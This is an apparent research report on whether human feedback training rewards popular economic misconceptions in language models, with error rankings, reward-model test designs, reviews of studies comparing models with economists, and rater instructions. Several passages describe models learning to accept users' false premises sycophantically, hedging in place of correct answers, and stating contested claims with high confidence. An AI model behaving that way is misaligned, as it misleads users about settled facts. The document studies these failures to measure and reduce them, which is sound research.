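The table applies the formula to claims about prices, trade, jobs and inflation, using the same assumed values as before. The higher figure in each range is for raters who hold the belief as often as the public does, and the lower figure is for raters who are 10 percentage points less likely to hold it.

| Claim | Public who hold it | Comparisons that reward it | Errors after training, from 10% |
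|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely rewarded** | | | |
| A price cap in a shortage brings more goods to market | 80% of those with an opinion favored such a law | 52–58% | 14–36% |
| A rent cap makes housing cheaper for everyone | Large majorities expect price controls to help; no exact share | Probably over 50% | Not calculated |
| **Near break-even** | | | |
| Gasoline prices jumped because oil companies wanted more profit | 73% in 1996 | 48–54% | 7–19% |
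| Adding 10% to a region's housing would not lower rents | 70% | 46–52% | 5–14% |
| The federal budget is sustainable without cutting Medicare and Medicaid or raising taxes on households under $250,000 | 68% | 45–51% | 4–11% |
| Car standards cut emissions more cheaply than a carbon tax | 64% | 42–48% | 2–7% |
| Higher interest rates raise inflation | The average household expects this; no exact share | Unknown | Not calculated |
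| **Unlikely to be rewarded** | | | |
| Unemployment is at a 50-year high | 49% in 2024 | 33–39% | About 1% or less |
| The 2009 stimulus did not lower unemployment | 41% | 29–35% | Under 1% |
| NAFTA left Americans worse off on average | 38% | 27–33% | Under 1% |
| Foreign countries pay most of a tariff | Probably under half | Probably under 40% | Under 2% |
| **No agreed answer** | | | |
| "Buy American" rules raise factory employment | 76% | – | – |
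| A $15 minimum wage costs many jobs | – | – | – |
| AI will cause lasting unemployment | – | – | – |
| Immigration lowers low-skilled workers' wages | – | – | – |
| Chinese imports did permanent harm to factory towns | – | – | – |

*Assumes a = 0.7, b = 0.1 and s = 5. All the surveys covered Americans.*

Errors about prices are at the top of the table and errors about trade are near the bottom. On trade, at least as many people usually hold the economists' view as reject it, so ordinary feedback should push a model toward the right answer.

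The two claims in the first group have the weakest evidence. The 80% figure comes from about 40 people, who were judging a law, not predicting whether more goods would arrive. The evidence on rent caps covers price controls in general and compares them with building more homes. Asking raters directly about the two factual claims would cost little, and their answers could move either claim into another group.

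The wording of a survey question can affect the answers as much as what people believe. In 1996, 73% of the public blamed the oil companies when the survey offered them as the alternative to supply and demand. In Sapienza and Zingales's survey, only about 37% rejected the statement that market factors explain most changes in gasoline prices. With that share, the false answer would win 32% of comparisons and feedback would correct the error. A rater comparing two answers is in a situation closer to the 1996 survey if one of the answers names the oil companies, and closer to Sapienza and Zingales's if neither does.

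The 70% figure for the housing claim overstates support for any single false answer, because it combines the 40% who thought more homes would raise prices with the 30% who expected no change. A false answer saying that new homes push rents up would win only 34% of comparisons. Opinions on housing supply are also unstable and change after a short explanation, so *a* is probably lower for this claim than for most.

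The public's share probably overstates the number of mistaken raters for car standards too, because some people who reject the carbon tax may accept an answer saying that its advantage depends on the government returning the revenue.

### What the calculation leaves out

#### Hedged answers

A model asked about car standards can also reply that experts disagree and that the answer depends on the details. Raters often find such replies hard to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a neutral reply to a question about whether a celebrity was a good role model. The reply could be read as balanced or evasive, and the same person scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

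If raters like hedging, training can replace both false and correct answers with hedges. Suppose the base model states the error 10% of the time, corrects it 70% of the time and hedges 20% of the time, and that raters prefer the hedge to the correction in 60% of comparisons. With the car-standards gap between the other two answers and a strength of 5, the trained model would state the error 3% of the time, correct it 31% of the time and hedge 66% of the time. A developer who counted only false statements would record an improvement and miss the fall in correct answers. A hedge may be the best answer for a contested claim, but for a settled claim it misleads users about what economists think.

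#### Length and fluency

Raters also respond to how an answer is written. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for raters' bias toward long or flattering answers. Their method estimates how much each comparison in the training data increases the reward model's errors on a small set of trusted examples. They used it to flag 100 suspicious comparisons in Anthropic's public preference data, and people who rechecked them judged 47 to be mislabeled. These were the most suspicious cases, so the rate in the whole dataset is probably much lower. The same method might find comparisons that reward economic errors if the trusted examples were about economics.

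Small advantages in style are as large as the belief gaps in the table. On gasoline prices, the gap is 0.15 in favor of the popular answer if raters think like the public. Suppose one answer would win 55% of comparisons on style alone, which is worth 0.20. If the correct answer has this advantage, errors fall from 10% to 8%. If the popular answer has it, they rise to 39%, compared with 19% when the styles are equal. Economists' explanations are often longer, which may help them with raters who like long answers, but the popular story is usually easier to follow. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

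#### Raters who look things up

Raters who believe an error may stop favoring it if they check the claim before choosing. Feedback would stop rewarding the price-cap error if about one in six believers checked the claim, accepted the correction and then chose as other raters do. For the gasoline-price error, about one in eleven would be enough.

Sapienza and Zingales's experiment with the experts' verdict gives a rough idea of whether this is realistic. If the rises of 3 points on the carbon tax and 5 points on NAFTA all came from people who had disagreed, hearing the verdict persuaded about 5% of them on the carbon tax and 13% on NAFTA. A bare statement about experts might therefore be enough to change which answer feedback rewards for claims near break-even, but probably not for those well above it. A rater who searches will usually find an argument as well as the verdict, and sometimes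 a confident article that repeats the popular belief.

#### Users who state their own view

The table assumes that one person asks the question and another rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture concerns the case where the same person does both. In that case, the belief share is probably close to 100%, whatever it is among the public, because people who write a question with a false premise usually believe it. With the same assumed values, 70% of comparisons would then reward the error, and training would raise the error rate from 10% to 88%.

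This could affect claims that look safe in the table. Only 38% of the public thought NAFTA had left Americans worse off, but nearly all users who ask a chatbot why NAFTA made the country poorer probably believe it did. If a developer trains on those users' votes on replies to their own questions, the model may learn to accept the premise when a question contains it, while still answering correctly when someone asks neutrally whether NAFTA helped.

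## Testing whether trained models make these errors

A chatbot that repeats a popular economic error may have learned it from raters or from its pretraining text, which includes newspaper columns and forum posts with the same mistakes. Two measurements together can separate these causes. A developer can ask the model the same questions before and after feedback training to see whether the error became more common. The developer can also use the reward model to score pairs of answers that differ only in whether they contain the error. If the error became more common and the false answers score higher, feedback is the likely cause.

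Suppose a trained model gives the popular answer on rent caps 25% of the time. If the base model gave it 10% of the time, training tripled the odds; if 25%, training made no difference; and if 50%, training cut the odds to a third. Users would get the popular answer equally often in all three cases, so the base model must also be tested to measure the effect of training.

### A test with one pair of answers

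In the rent case, for example, the developer writes two short answers to the question of whether a rent cap would make housing cheaper for everyone in a city.

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| False | A rent cap makes housing cheaper for everyone in the city. Landlords can no longer charge as much, so sitting tenants and new arrivals both pay less. |
| Correct | A rent cap makes housing cheaper for some people in the city. Landlords rent out fewer homes over time, so sitting tenants gain but newcomers lose out. |

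Both answers have 27 words and begin the same way, and neither recommends or opposes a cap. The developer has the reward model score each answer to the question. If the false answer scores 0.4 higher, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that raters would prefer it about 60% of the time.

One pair is weak evidence, because the score may depend on a gloomy phrase such as "lose out". The developer needs a dozen or more pairs for each claim, with varied wording. It also helps to include control pairs on a question where the public and economists agree, such as whether a poor harvest raises the price of wheat. If the false answers score higher on the controls too, the problem is not specific to raters' beliefs about housing.

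Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used this method on political opinions in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and written to be similar in style and length. They also trained a simple model that used only short sequences of words, to check whether word choice alone could explain a difference in scores. A test of economic errors could use the same design with true and false claims in place of the opinions.

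To compare the model before and after training, the developer has to ask questions in the same format both times. A base model does not reliably answer questions, so each one has to be presented as text to complete, such as an entry on a page of questions and answers. A grader sorts the answers into false, correct and hedged. If errors rise from 10% to 25%, about a hundred answers from each model are enough to detect the change. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7%, which the formula predicted for the claim about car standards, takes about 1,350 answers from each.

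Even then, a difference between a base model and the released product reflects everything the developer did in between, including training on example answers, written rules and AI graders. A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of one model, one on the raters' comparisons as they stand and the other on the same comparisons with the labels on economic questions corrected. Both copies have the same pretraining, so a consistent difference in their answers must come from the labels.

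### Wording, roles and hedges

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and language models may do the same. To guard against this, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote every policy proposal in *From Delegates to Trustees* in two opposing forms, so that a "yes" to one meant the same as a "no" to the other. For rent caps, a developer could ask whether a cap makes housing cheaper for everyone and, separately, whether it leaves some renters worse off. The order of the options also matters in a multiple-choice test, so Bank of England economists Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) shuffled them for every simulated respondent in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*.

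Assigning the model a role can change its answers much more. In the 2025 study, Fulay and colleagues had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. Support for increasing immigration averaged 59% when the models predicted how each person would vote and 92% when they estimated what would be best for each person in the long run. A researcher who begins with "You are an expert economist" may therefore get the economists' answer from a model that gives ordinary users the popular one. A test of what users receive has to ask a plain question without assigning a role.

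Hedging makes models harder to test. A test that makes a model choose between "agree" and "disagree" removes the hedges a user would see, while a test that accepts free-form answers may count "experts disagree" as correct on a settled claim. Even on a five-point scale, models avoid strong answers. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul found that models chose "strongly agree" in 0.1% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the economists.

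### How closely models match economists

The first tests gave chatbots the surveys that economists had answered. Coupé (2024), in *Revealed Preferences*, did this repeatedly with two versions of ChatGPT. The older version, GPT-3.5, had strong opinions, while GPT-4o answered more like an average economist. But Coupé found little evidence that widespread use of GPT-4o could narrow the gap between the public's and economists' views on economic issues.

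The four models in *From Delegates to Trustees* also voted without role-playing anyone. When they did, all four sided with the experts on five policies with strong expert agreement. Only one of the five, free trade, was mainly about economics, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the prediction that feedback would rarely reward errors about trade.

In the largest comparison, published in March 2026, Gürdal and Torul gave 885 statements from the Clark Center's American, European and finance panels to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Each model chose one of the five answers, explained its choice in a sentence or two and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The share of a model's answers that matched the economists' most common answer ranged from 45% for xAI's Grok 4.1 to 65% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash.

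These figures look low because the measure is strict. A model that chose "agree" when most economists chose "strongly agree" got no credit, although it was on the right side. The economists matched their panel's most common answer only 52% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models did better than a typical panelist. Counting answers one step away as matches raises the models' scores to between 78% and 97%, but this is too generous, because "uncertain" then matches "agree". Finding rewarded errors requires knowing the share of settled claims on which a model took the wrong side, and neither measure shows this.

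The models' answers were further from the economists' when the economists were divided. When the share of uncertain economists was 30 percentage points higher, the models' answers were on average about a quarter of a step further from the economists' most common answer on the five-step scale. The models also matched the economists less often on statements published after 2019, but most of that decline disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for disagreement among the economists.

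A model that departs from the panel's most common answer on a contested claim has not made an error, since only 40% of the panel may have given that answer. The models' confidence is a bigger concern. They rated it 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 for the economists, and it stayed high on the most divisive groups of questions. The models also agreed with one another far more than economists do. On the third of statements that divided the panel most, two models gave the same answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for two economists. Someone who asks three chatbots about the minimum wage may therefore get the same opinion from all of them.

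#### The lean toward market-oriented economists

Gürdal and Torul also tested whether models matched some economists more than others on the same statement. They compared the rest of the panelists with a market-oriented group from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, and with a more interventionist group from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. Thirteen of the 15 models matched the market-oriented group significantly more closely than they matched the rest. The difference was 3.8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.8 for GPT-5.2.

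This is weaker evidence of a lean than it seems, because models also tended to match the interventionist group more than the rest. GPT-5.2 matched the two groups almost equally. The market-oriented group had the larger advantage in only 10 of the 15 models, and a fair coin tossed 15 times lands heads at least ten times about 15% of the time. The sample also appears to include abstentions, which made up 18% of responses and can never match a model's vote. If the economists at Chicago and Hoover abstain less often than others, they will look closer to every model.

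The prompt told each model that it was "an expert academic economist", so the results measure how well models can reproduce economists' views on request, not what they tell users by default. Some of the agreement may come from memorization, since the Clark Center publishes its results and commentators write about them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose sharply on statements that the Center published just after the model's training data ended, but Claude 3 Haiku showed no such increase.

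Gürdal and Torul tried to get around the models' reluctance to choose extreme answers. They compared each model's written explanation with five sample explanations, one for each possible answer, and measured which ones it most resembled. On this measure, "strongly agree" had a weight of 22%. They think training for neutrality is the most likely reason models almost never choose that answer outright, but they tested no base models, so they can't tell whether feedback caused it. All five answers also had weights between 14 and 24%, which is close to what a very noisy measure would produce.

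### Whether models err toward government intervention

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, took their correct answers from published research. They started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each recording a cause, an outcome and the direction of the effect. Four language models then labeled which direction a supporter of government intervention would expect and which a supporter of free markets would expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. For example, a supporter of intervention might expect a higher minimum wage not to reduce employment, while a supporter of free markets would expect job losses. Two economics professors checked 126 of the classifications and accepted more than 90%.

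The main comparison used the 878 findings whose published result matched one of the two expectations. Twenty models received a paragraph of background on each study and predicted whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed. Anyone can download an open model, but closed models are available only through their developers' services.

| Models | Accuracy when evidence favored intervention | Accuracy when evidence favored markets | Gap (points) |
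|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.5 |
| 7 open | 66.1% | 51.9% | 14.2 |

*Average accuracy on the 878 contested findings. Gaps come from unrounded figures.*

The gap was positive in 17 of the 20 models and slightly negative in Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.9 points), Claude Opus 4.6 (3.3) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.4). It was 20 points in healthcare and 15 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1 point in trade. The trade result fits the prediction that ordinary raters wouldn't push models toward errors about trade. However, only 38 of the findings were about trade, so including two or three different studies could have moved the gap by 10 points.

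Lee and colleagues checked whether the findings that favored markets were simply harder to predict. They had a model rate the difficulty of each finding, then compared 352 findings on each side, matched by subject and difficulty rating. The average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. The gap also persisted under five rewordings of the prompt, tested on 16 models, ranging from 7.4 to 9.6 points for closed models and from 13.1 to 14.6 for open ones. Showing a model one solved example did not reliably remove the gap either.

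A simpler explanation accounts for much of the gap. Of the 878 findings, 57.7% favored intervention. Suppose a model gets 35% of them right from real knowledge and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention side 57.7% of the time because published findings lean that way. Its accuracy would be

when evidence favored intervention: 35% + 65% × 0.577 = 72.5%

when evidence favored markets: 35% + 65% × 0.423 = 62.5%

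That is a gap of 10 points without any ideology, and the closed models' actual accuracies were 72.5% and 64.1%. Lee and colleagues note that the models' predictions closely tracked the balance of the published findings. Guessing of this kind could produce a gap of at most 15.4 points, which would occur in a model with no knowledge. Five of the 20 models exceeded that limit, four of them by less than 2 points. The fifth, Alibaba's Qwen 3-8B, had a gap of 20.3 points, so something besides guessing probably contributed.

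Whatever its cause, the gap means that a user who asks about a policy that research has found harmful is more likely to get a wrong answer if the policy is an intervention. But wrongly predicting one study's result is a different kind of mistake from rejecting a settled claim, because each finding comes from a single paper in a particular setting, and journals may be more likely to publish some results than others.

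### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Gürdal and Torul found that models lean toward market-oriented economists, while Lee and colleagues found errors that favored intervention. Both can be true because Gürdal and Torul measured whose votes a model matches, and Lee and colleagues measured whether it misses more findings on one side than on the other. A model could match Chicago economists a point or two more often across 885 statements and still underestimate the evidence for markets on a separate set of disputed findings.

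How market-oriented a model looks also depends on the choice of questions. Most economists, including interventionists, accept a market-friendly answer on many of the panel statements, such as those about the benefits of trade, so a model that has learned this consensus can look market-oriented. Lee and colleagues removed every finding on which the two perspectives expected the same result, so their test leaves out most of what economists agree on.

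The conflict nearly disappears on disputed questions. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write answers imitating three well-known economists, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. On the 346 statements where the imitation Acemoglu and the imitation Cochrane were at least two steps apart, the explanations of 14 of the 15 models were closer to the imitation Acemoglu's. This is weak evidence, since a model wrote both imitations and the comparison relied on the noisy measure of explanations, but it points in the same direction as Lee and colleagues' result.

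Neither study compared models with the public, so neither can show whether models make popular errors. A model's leaning toward intervention is also poor evidence that it shares the public's mistakes. Many economists think a modest minimum wage need not reduce employment, a view that fits an interventionist outlook. In the 1996 SAEE, the public was much more likely than economists to blame high taxes for the economy's problems, which is not an interventionist view. A model could lean toward or against intervention without making any of the errors in the predicted ranking.

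Both sets of models also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Lee and colleagues found that the newest models they tested did better than earlier ones on findings that favored markets, so the average gap they reported may already be out of date.

### Priorities and impersonations

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, measured how models weigh economic outcomes when rating policies. GPT-4o mini played a minister or central banker and scored a proposed policy from 0 to 100, given forecasts of its effects. Chupilkin varied seven forecasts independently, which gave 128 combinations for each of five kinds of policy, and ran each combination 100 times. He then estimated how much each forecast changed the score.

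| Forecast | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 |
| Greater risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Faster growth | +2.9 |

*Average effect on GPT-4o mini's score for a policy, across all five kinds.*

Four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also reacted most strongly to unemployment when Chupilkin tested them on a spending package. The pattern resembles make-work bias, but preferring low unemployment to fast growth is a value judgment rather than an error. The ranking of factors also depends on the amounts Chupilkin chose. The growth forecasts differed by only 1.5 percentage points, while the debt forecasts were 60% and 90% of GDP. A larger difference in growth would probably have had more effect.

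The Bank of England study by Anesti and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could imitate the public's answers to the Bank's survey of inflation attitudes. They had the model play British households of different ages, incomes and regions, and gave it recent price rises for food, restaurants, energy and everything else. Its training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in British inflation, so it could not have memorised what happened next. Like those of real respondents, the model's answers responded strongly to food prices. They also matched some of the differences among real households, such as those by income and housing, but were weakly related to the answers of the individuals it was imitating.

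The study shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo could reproduce a popular misperception, so feedback could strengthen or weaken that tendency. It doesn't show that a chatbot will overestimate inflation when a user asks about it, because the study prompted the model to imitate a member of a household, and a good imitation should include that household's mistakes. The model's answers were also inconsistent about how the parts of a price index add up, and their sensitivity to some price rises had unexplained jumps.

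An expanded version of the study, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026), also found that when the researchers gave models no price information, the inflation the models reported was about three percentage points higher for each year later they were released, even among models with the same stated training cutoff. The researchers see this as a sign that information about the surge leaked into later models. Anyone comparing a model's beliefs about inflation before and after feedback would have to rule out such leaks, because training can add new facts as well as raters' opinions.

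### Whether the leanings come from pretraining text

If pretraining text alone explained these leanings, raters' beliefs would matter little. The most direct evidence on this comes from two models that Lee and colleagues could test both before and after *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

| Model | Accuracy on contested findings | Gap favoring intervention (points) |
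|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-14B, base | 44.3% | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3-14B, after tuning | 52.2% | 16.4 |
| Qwen 3-8B, base | 46.3% | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3-8B, after tuning | 57.5% | 20.3 |

*Two models before and after instruction tuning.*

The larger base model already had about 70% of its final gap, and the smaller one had half, so much of the lean comes from pretraining. Tuning made both models more accurate, which should have narrowed the gap because a model that knows more answers guesses less. The gap widened instead, so something in the tuning seems to have added to the lean.

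Human raters may not have been the cause. Lee and colleagues compared only the starting and finishing points, so they can't separate the effect of raters' comparisons from that of example answers or AI-written data. Both models also come from the same company and are small by current standards.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human preferences, and all three gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements. They then trained their own reward models on factual data instead of preferences, using three base models of different sizes and four datasets, which covered science questions, statements checked against Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. Eleven of the 12 combinations still gave left-leaning statements higher scores, even after the researchers had removed the little political content they found, so raters' politics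 may not fully explain the lean.

The simple model that used only short word sequences showed a similar pattern for the everyday facts, so style may explain the lean there, but it did not explain the lean in the other three datasets. Fulay and colleagues concluded that the source of the lean needs more research and suggested that knowledge from pretraining might be part of it.

In their results, left-leaning statements scored higher overall, but right-leaning statements about taxes scored higher in the reward models trained on human preferences. The reward models trained only on facts showed the same reversal, although no rater's opinion about taxes had gone into their training. A researcher who had tested only the preference-trained models could easily have blamed raters for the reversal, since it fits the popular belief that taxes are too high, and that conclusion would have been wrong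 or at least premature.

Research on other kinds of political opinion suggests that tuning has a larger effect. According to Fulay and colleagues, a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues found that base models tended to be further right and moved left after fine-tuning. The differences among Anthropic's models also suggest that tuning matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 12.8 points in favor of intervention, while Opus 4.6 leaned slightly toward markets. Companies mostly don't disclose what text they train on. If they use broadly similar public text for all their models, later training probably explains part of this difference, though the models also differ in size.

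A model's initial leaning on economics therefore most likely comes from pretraining, and later training can strengthen, weaken or reverse it. The base model's answer to each question can help a developer look for errors that feedback rewards, because feedback adds the most errors where the base model is already unsure.

### Following a belief from rater to model

No published study appears to have measured raters' beliefs about economics and then checked whether those beliefs show up in a trained model's answers. Surveys have measured the public's beliefs, but not their effect on models. Sharma and colleagues recorded crowd workers' choices between a misconception and its correction, but not what the workers believed. Gürdal and Torul tested finished models, as did Lee and colleagues, but the models' raters, if they had any, are unknown. The link between raters' economic beliefs and models'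 economic errors is an inference from these separate studies.

Researchers outside large companies could run a small version of the missing experiment. They could ask 300 raters what they believe about ten claims, some from the top of the predicted ranking and some from the bottom. A few weeks later, when the survey was less fresh in their minds, the same raters would compare pairs of answers like those about rent caps. Recording who made each choice would let the researchers estimate directly how often believers and non-believers choose the false answer, instead of assuming 70% and 10%.

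They could then fit a reward model to the choices and train two copies of an open model such as Qwen 3-8B, which has a base version, one on the raters' own labels and the other on corrected labels. With 300 raters, the estimated share of choices that reward an error would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the error rate for the claim that price caps bring more goods to market from the rate for the claim that NAFTA left Americans worse off, but not to settle claims near break-even, such as the one about oil companies and gasoline prices.

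If raters' beliefs are the main cause of the errors, errors about price caps and rent caps should become more common in the copy trained on the raters' own labels, and errors about NAFTA and tariffs should become rarer. If errors about NAFTA rose as much as errors about rent caps, raters' beliefs could not be the main cause, and the developer would need to look at the style of the answers instead.

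## Writing instructions and choosing raters for economic questions

If tests trace an economic error to raters' choices, the developer has to change how raters choose, because the agreement penalty only returns errors to the base model's rate. Better labels can reduce errors below that rate, and their quality depends on what the instructions ask raters to judge and on who the raters are.

### Labeling claims before raters compare answers

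An answer about rent caps usually makes several claims, and a single overall verdict doesn't show which claim decided it. The developer should split each answer into single claims before raters see it, and mark each claim as positive or normative. A positive claim then counts as settled or contested under the working rule, or according to the research if economists have not voted on it. Suppose the economists' answer on rent caps also made a claim about the total number of homes and ended with advice.

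| Claim in the answer | Type | Label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting tenants pay less than they otherwise would | Positive | Settled | Konstantin Kholodilin's 2024 review of the research |
| Landlords offer fewer rental homes over time | Positive | Settled | Clark panel vote, 2012; Kholodilin's review |
| The city ends up with fewer homes in total | Positive | Contested | Studies in which controlled homes became owner-occupied |
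| The city should not cap rents | Normative | No correct answer | None |

Along with a source's name, raters need a note giving its finding in a sentence or two, its date, and what it leaves out. For the second claim, the note could explain that 81% of the panel disagreed in 2012 that rent limits had improved affordable housing, and that the vote was about New York and San Francisco, not about mild caps that exempt new buildings.

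The instructions themselves can be short:

> For each factual claim, mark whether the attached source supports it, contradicts it or does not cover it. Use the source even if you disagree with it. If you think the source is wrong or out of date, report it. Do not mark an answer down because you dislike the policy it seems to favor.

Raters should judge clarity and helpfulness only after this step, because people who judge everything at once tend to give correctness and overall quality the same score. They should rank an answer that contradicts a settled claim below one that doesn't, even if it reads better.

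This system gives more power to whoever chooses the sources. If a note is wrong, every rater who follows it repeats the mistake, and a majority vote won't catch it. Letting raters report notes is a partial safeguard, since an economist can reread any note that several raters have questioned. The work is manageable because each note covers a claim, so one note on who pays tariffs can be used for every comparison on that question.

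### Sample labels for three questions

| | Who pays a tariff? | Would a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Should the government redistribute more income? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label** | Settled | Contested | Normative |
| **Source** | New York Fed estimates for 2025 (2026) | AEA survey (2020); Clark panel vote (2021) | None for the verdict; notes for any factual claims |
| **A good answer** | Importers pay the tax, and Americans bore roughly nine-tenths of the cost in 2025 | It depends on the size of the increase and on local wages, and studies point both ways | Explains the values and likely effects, and leaves the verdict to the user |
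| **A bad answer raters might prefer** | Foreign countries pay it | Yes, it always destroys jobs | Yes, because most economists want more equality |
| **Another one** | Shoppers pay all of it at the till | No, research has proved that it doesn't | No, because it makes everyone poorer |

A rater who supports tariffs may prefer an answer saying that foreigners pay them. A rater who opposes tariffs may prefer one saying that shoppers pay the full amount, which is closer to the truth but still wrong, because only part of the cost had reached shelf prices in 2025. The note to raters should also mention that foreign steelmakers eventually absorbed about half of the 2018 steel tariffs. Otherwise, a rater might mark down an accurate answer for saying that exporters sometimes pay a share.

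A rater's politics will probably decide which bad answer about the minimum wage looks better. A reply that says only "economists disagree" is accurate but not very useful. A good reply explains why employers might cut jobs and why they might not, and adds that most estimates come from small increases and are a weaker guide to large ones. It also separates the effect on jobs from the question of whether higher pay is worth some job losses.

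Most AEA respondents want incomes to be more equal, but economists have no special authority on what is fair. The claim that redistribution makes everyone poorer is a positive claim, about facts rather than values, so it needs its own label. It is false if the people who receive the money end up with more. A good answer might say that people who care most about the poorest will usually want more redistribution, and that people who think workers are entitled to what they earn will usually want less. It would add that both groups should care how much higher taxes discourage work, and that economists still disagree about the size of that effect. Raters should compare two such answers on their facts and on how fairly they present each position.

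### What developers' published norms say

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company's models should behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists its rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum." Both are user-level rules, so a user can override them. If a user asks for a one-sided essay in favor of tariffs, raters should not penalize it for being one-sided, but they should still penalize false figures.

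OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's "own view of what is good for society," because that would put it in the position of judging moral questions very broadly. The argument is about obedience, but it also counts against training a model to favor one side on redistribution.

In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model, Anthropic asks for balanced information on contested questions but warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

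A rater cannot learn from either company's norms whether a particular economic claim is contested. The LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* made the early criticism that presenting "both sides" is too crude, and that a model should separate empirical claims from value judgments. Splitting answers into claims makes this separation during rating, where it can affect training.

### Lay raters with sources

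Whether lay raters will accept a source that contradicts them depends partly on persuasion, which economists have tested on rent control. Panadés and Brandts, in *Dispelling Misconceptions about Economics*, describe experiments with two written explanations of the harm rent control does. One was a plain account, and the other was a *refutation*, which states the popular belief, says it is wrong and explains why. Both moved beliefs toward the experts' view, but the refutation did no better than the plain account.

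*Tendiendo puentes entre las ciencias sociales y la ciudadanía* (Brandts, Busom and Lopez-Mayan, 2025), a Spanish review of this research, reports that more than 80% of the students thought rent control would help more people get housing before they read either text, and about 60% still thought so afterward. At about 1,200 words, the texts may have been too long. In a later experiment with about 1,000 Spanish adults, a video refutation cut the share from almost 80% to 32%, about 12 points lower than with texts half the original length.

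*Do giving voice and social information help in revising a misconception* (Brandts, Busom and Lopez-Mayan, 2025) reports the newest experiment, which used the same video with 1,432 adults in Spain. The video, which lasts under three minutes, acknowledges that people want fair access to housing, describes the evidence against rent control and suggests other policies. Some participants could also explain their views and comment on the video, and some of those then saw how earlier viewers had changed their minds.

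| What participants saw or did | Held the misconception before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 77% | 32% |
| Video and a chance to comment | 79% | 37% |
| The same, plus how earlier viewers as a whole had changed | 77% | 31% |
| The same, plus how earlier viewers on each side had changed | 80% | 26% |

*Share agreeing that rent control would increase the number of people with access to housing.*

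Only the last version did significantly better than the video alone. It showed how many of the people who had first held each opinion for the most common reason had kept that opinion. The researchers can't say why it worked better, and they ran it in 2023, almost two years after the video-only group.

These shares give a rough figure for rent caps, which the ranking of errors lacked. The statement differs slightly from "a rent cap makes housing cheaper for everyone", and Spanish adults may differ from American raters. With the same assumed values as before, raters would reward the error in 56% of comparisons if 77% of them believed it, and in 29% if 32% did. Those who still believe it after the video are probably harder to persuade, but even if they chose the false answer 90% of the time, it would win only 36% of comparisons.

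The real effect on raters is probably smaller. Participants answered again in the same session, while raters may work for months. Everyone in the newest experiment saw the video, so some of the change could come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted to hear.

A short note beside a comparison is also more like the brief texts that researchers tested in Germany than like a video. According to the review by Brandts and colleagues, texts of at most 100 words moderately reduced support for rent control in one German experiment. In another, the text about falling supply changed the views only of people who already doubted that rent control would increase the number of rental homes.

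For this reason, the instructions ask raters to apply the source even when they disagree with it. Nobody appears to have tested whether raters do. A developer could test this by giving the notes to half of its raters and comparing how often each half chooses the false answer.

#### What to put in a training video

Brandts and colleagues found that, of the participants who believed in rent control and gave a reason, 64 to 70% chose the right of everyone to an affordable rent. Evidence about supply doesn't refute that reason, because it is a value. A training video can correct the prediction about rent control's effects without disputing the value. Left-leaning participants were more likely to start with the misconception but no less willing to drop it.

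After watching the video, participants who moved toward the experts' view were also less likely to say they would vote for rent control in a referendum. That is a reasonable response to new evidence, but training raters this way may also shift their policy preferences. Asking raters to judge policy recommendations separately limits this effect.

Rent control may be an unusually easy case. In the trade experiments the review covers, Americans reacted more to information about the costs of trade than about its benefits. When the information contradicted their party's position, they held to their original view more firmly. In France, several kinds of information barely changed beliefs about a carbon tax, while a video study in 20 countries had somewhat more success. A developer should test rater training on each subject before relying on it.

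### Economists as raters

Economists make far fewer of the popular errors, but they also prefer answers that match their own beliefs, which does harm where the profession is divided. In the 2021 panel vote, 76% of those with an opinion expected a $15 minimum wage to lead to job losses in many states. If the panel's economists were the only raters, and chose between answers as the formula assumes other raters do, the answer that states job losses as fact would win about 56% of comparisons, and the model would learn to present a contested claim as settled.

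Hiring economists from a few similar departments would make this worse, since the panel's votes tilt mildly by department. A mix of fields, employers and political views would reduce it, but can't remove a belief that nearly all economists share.

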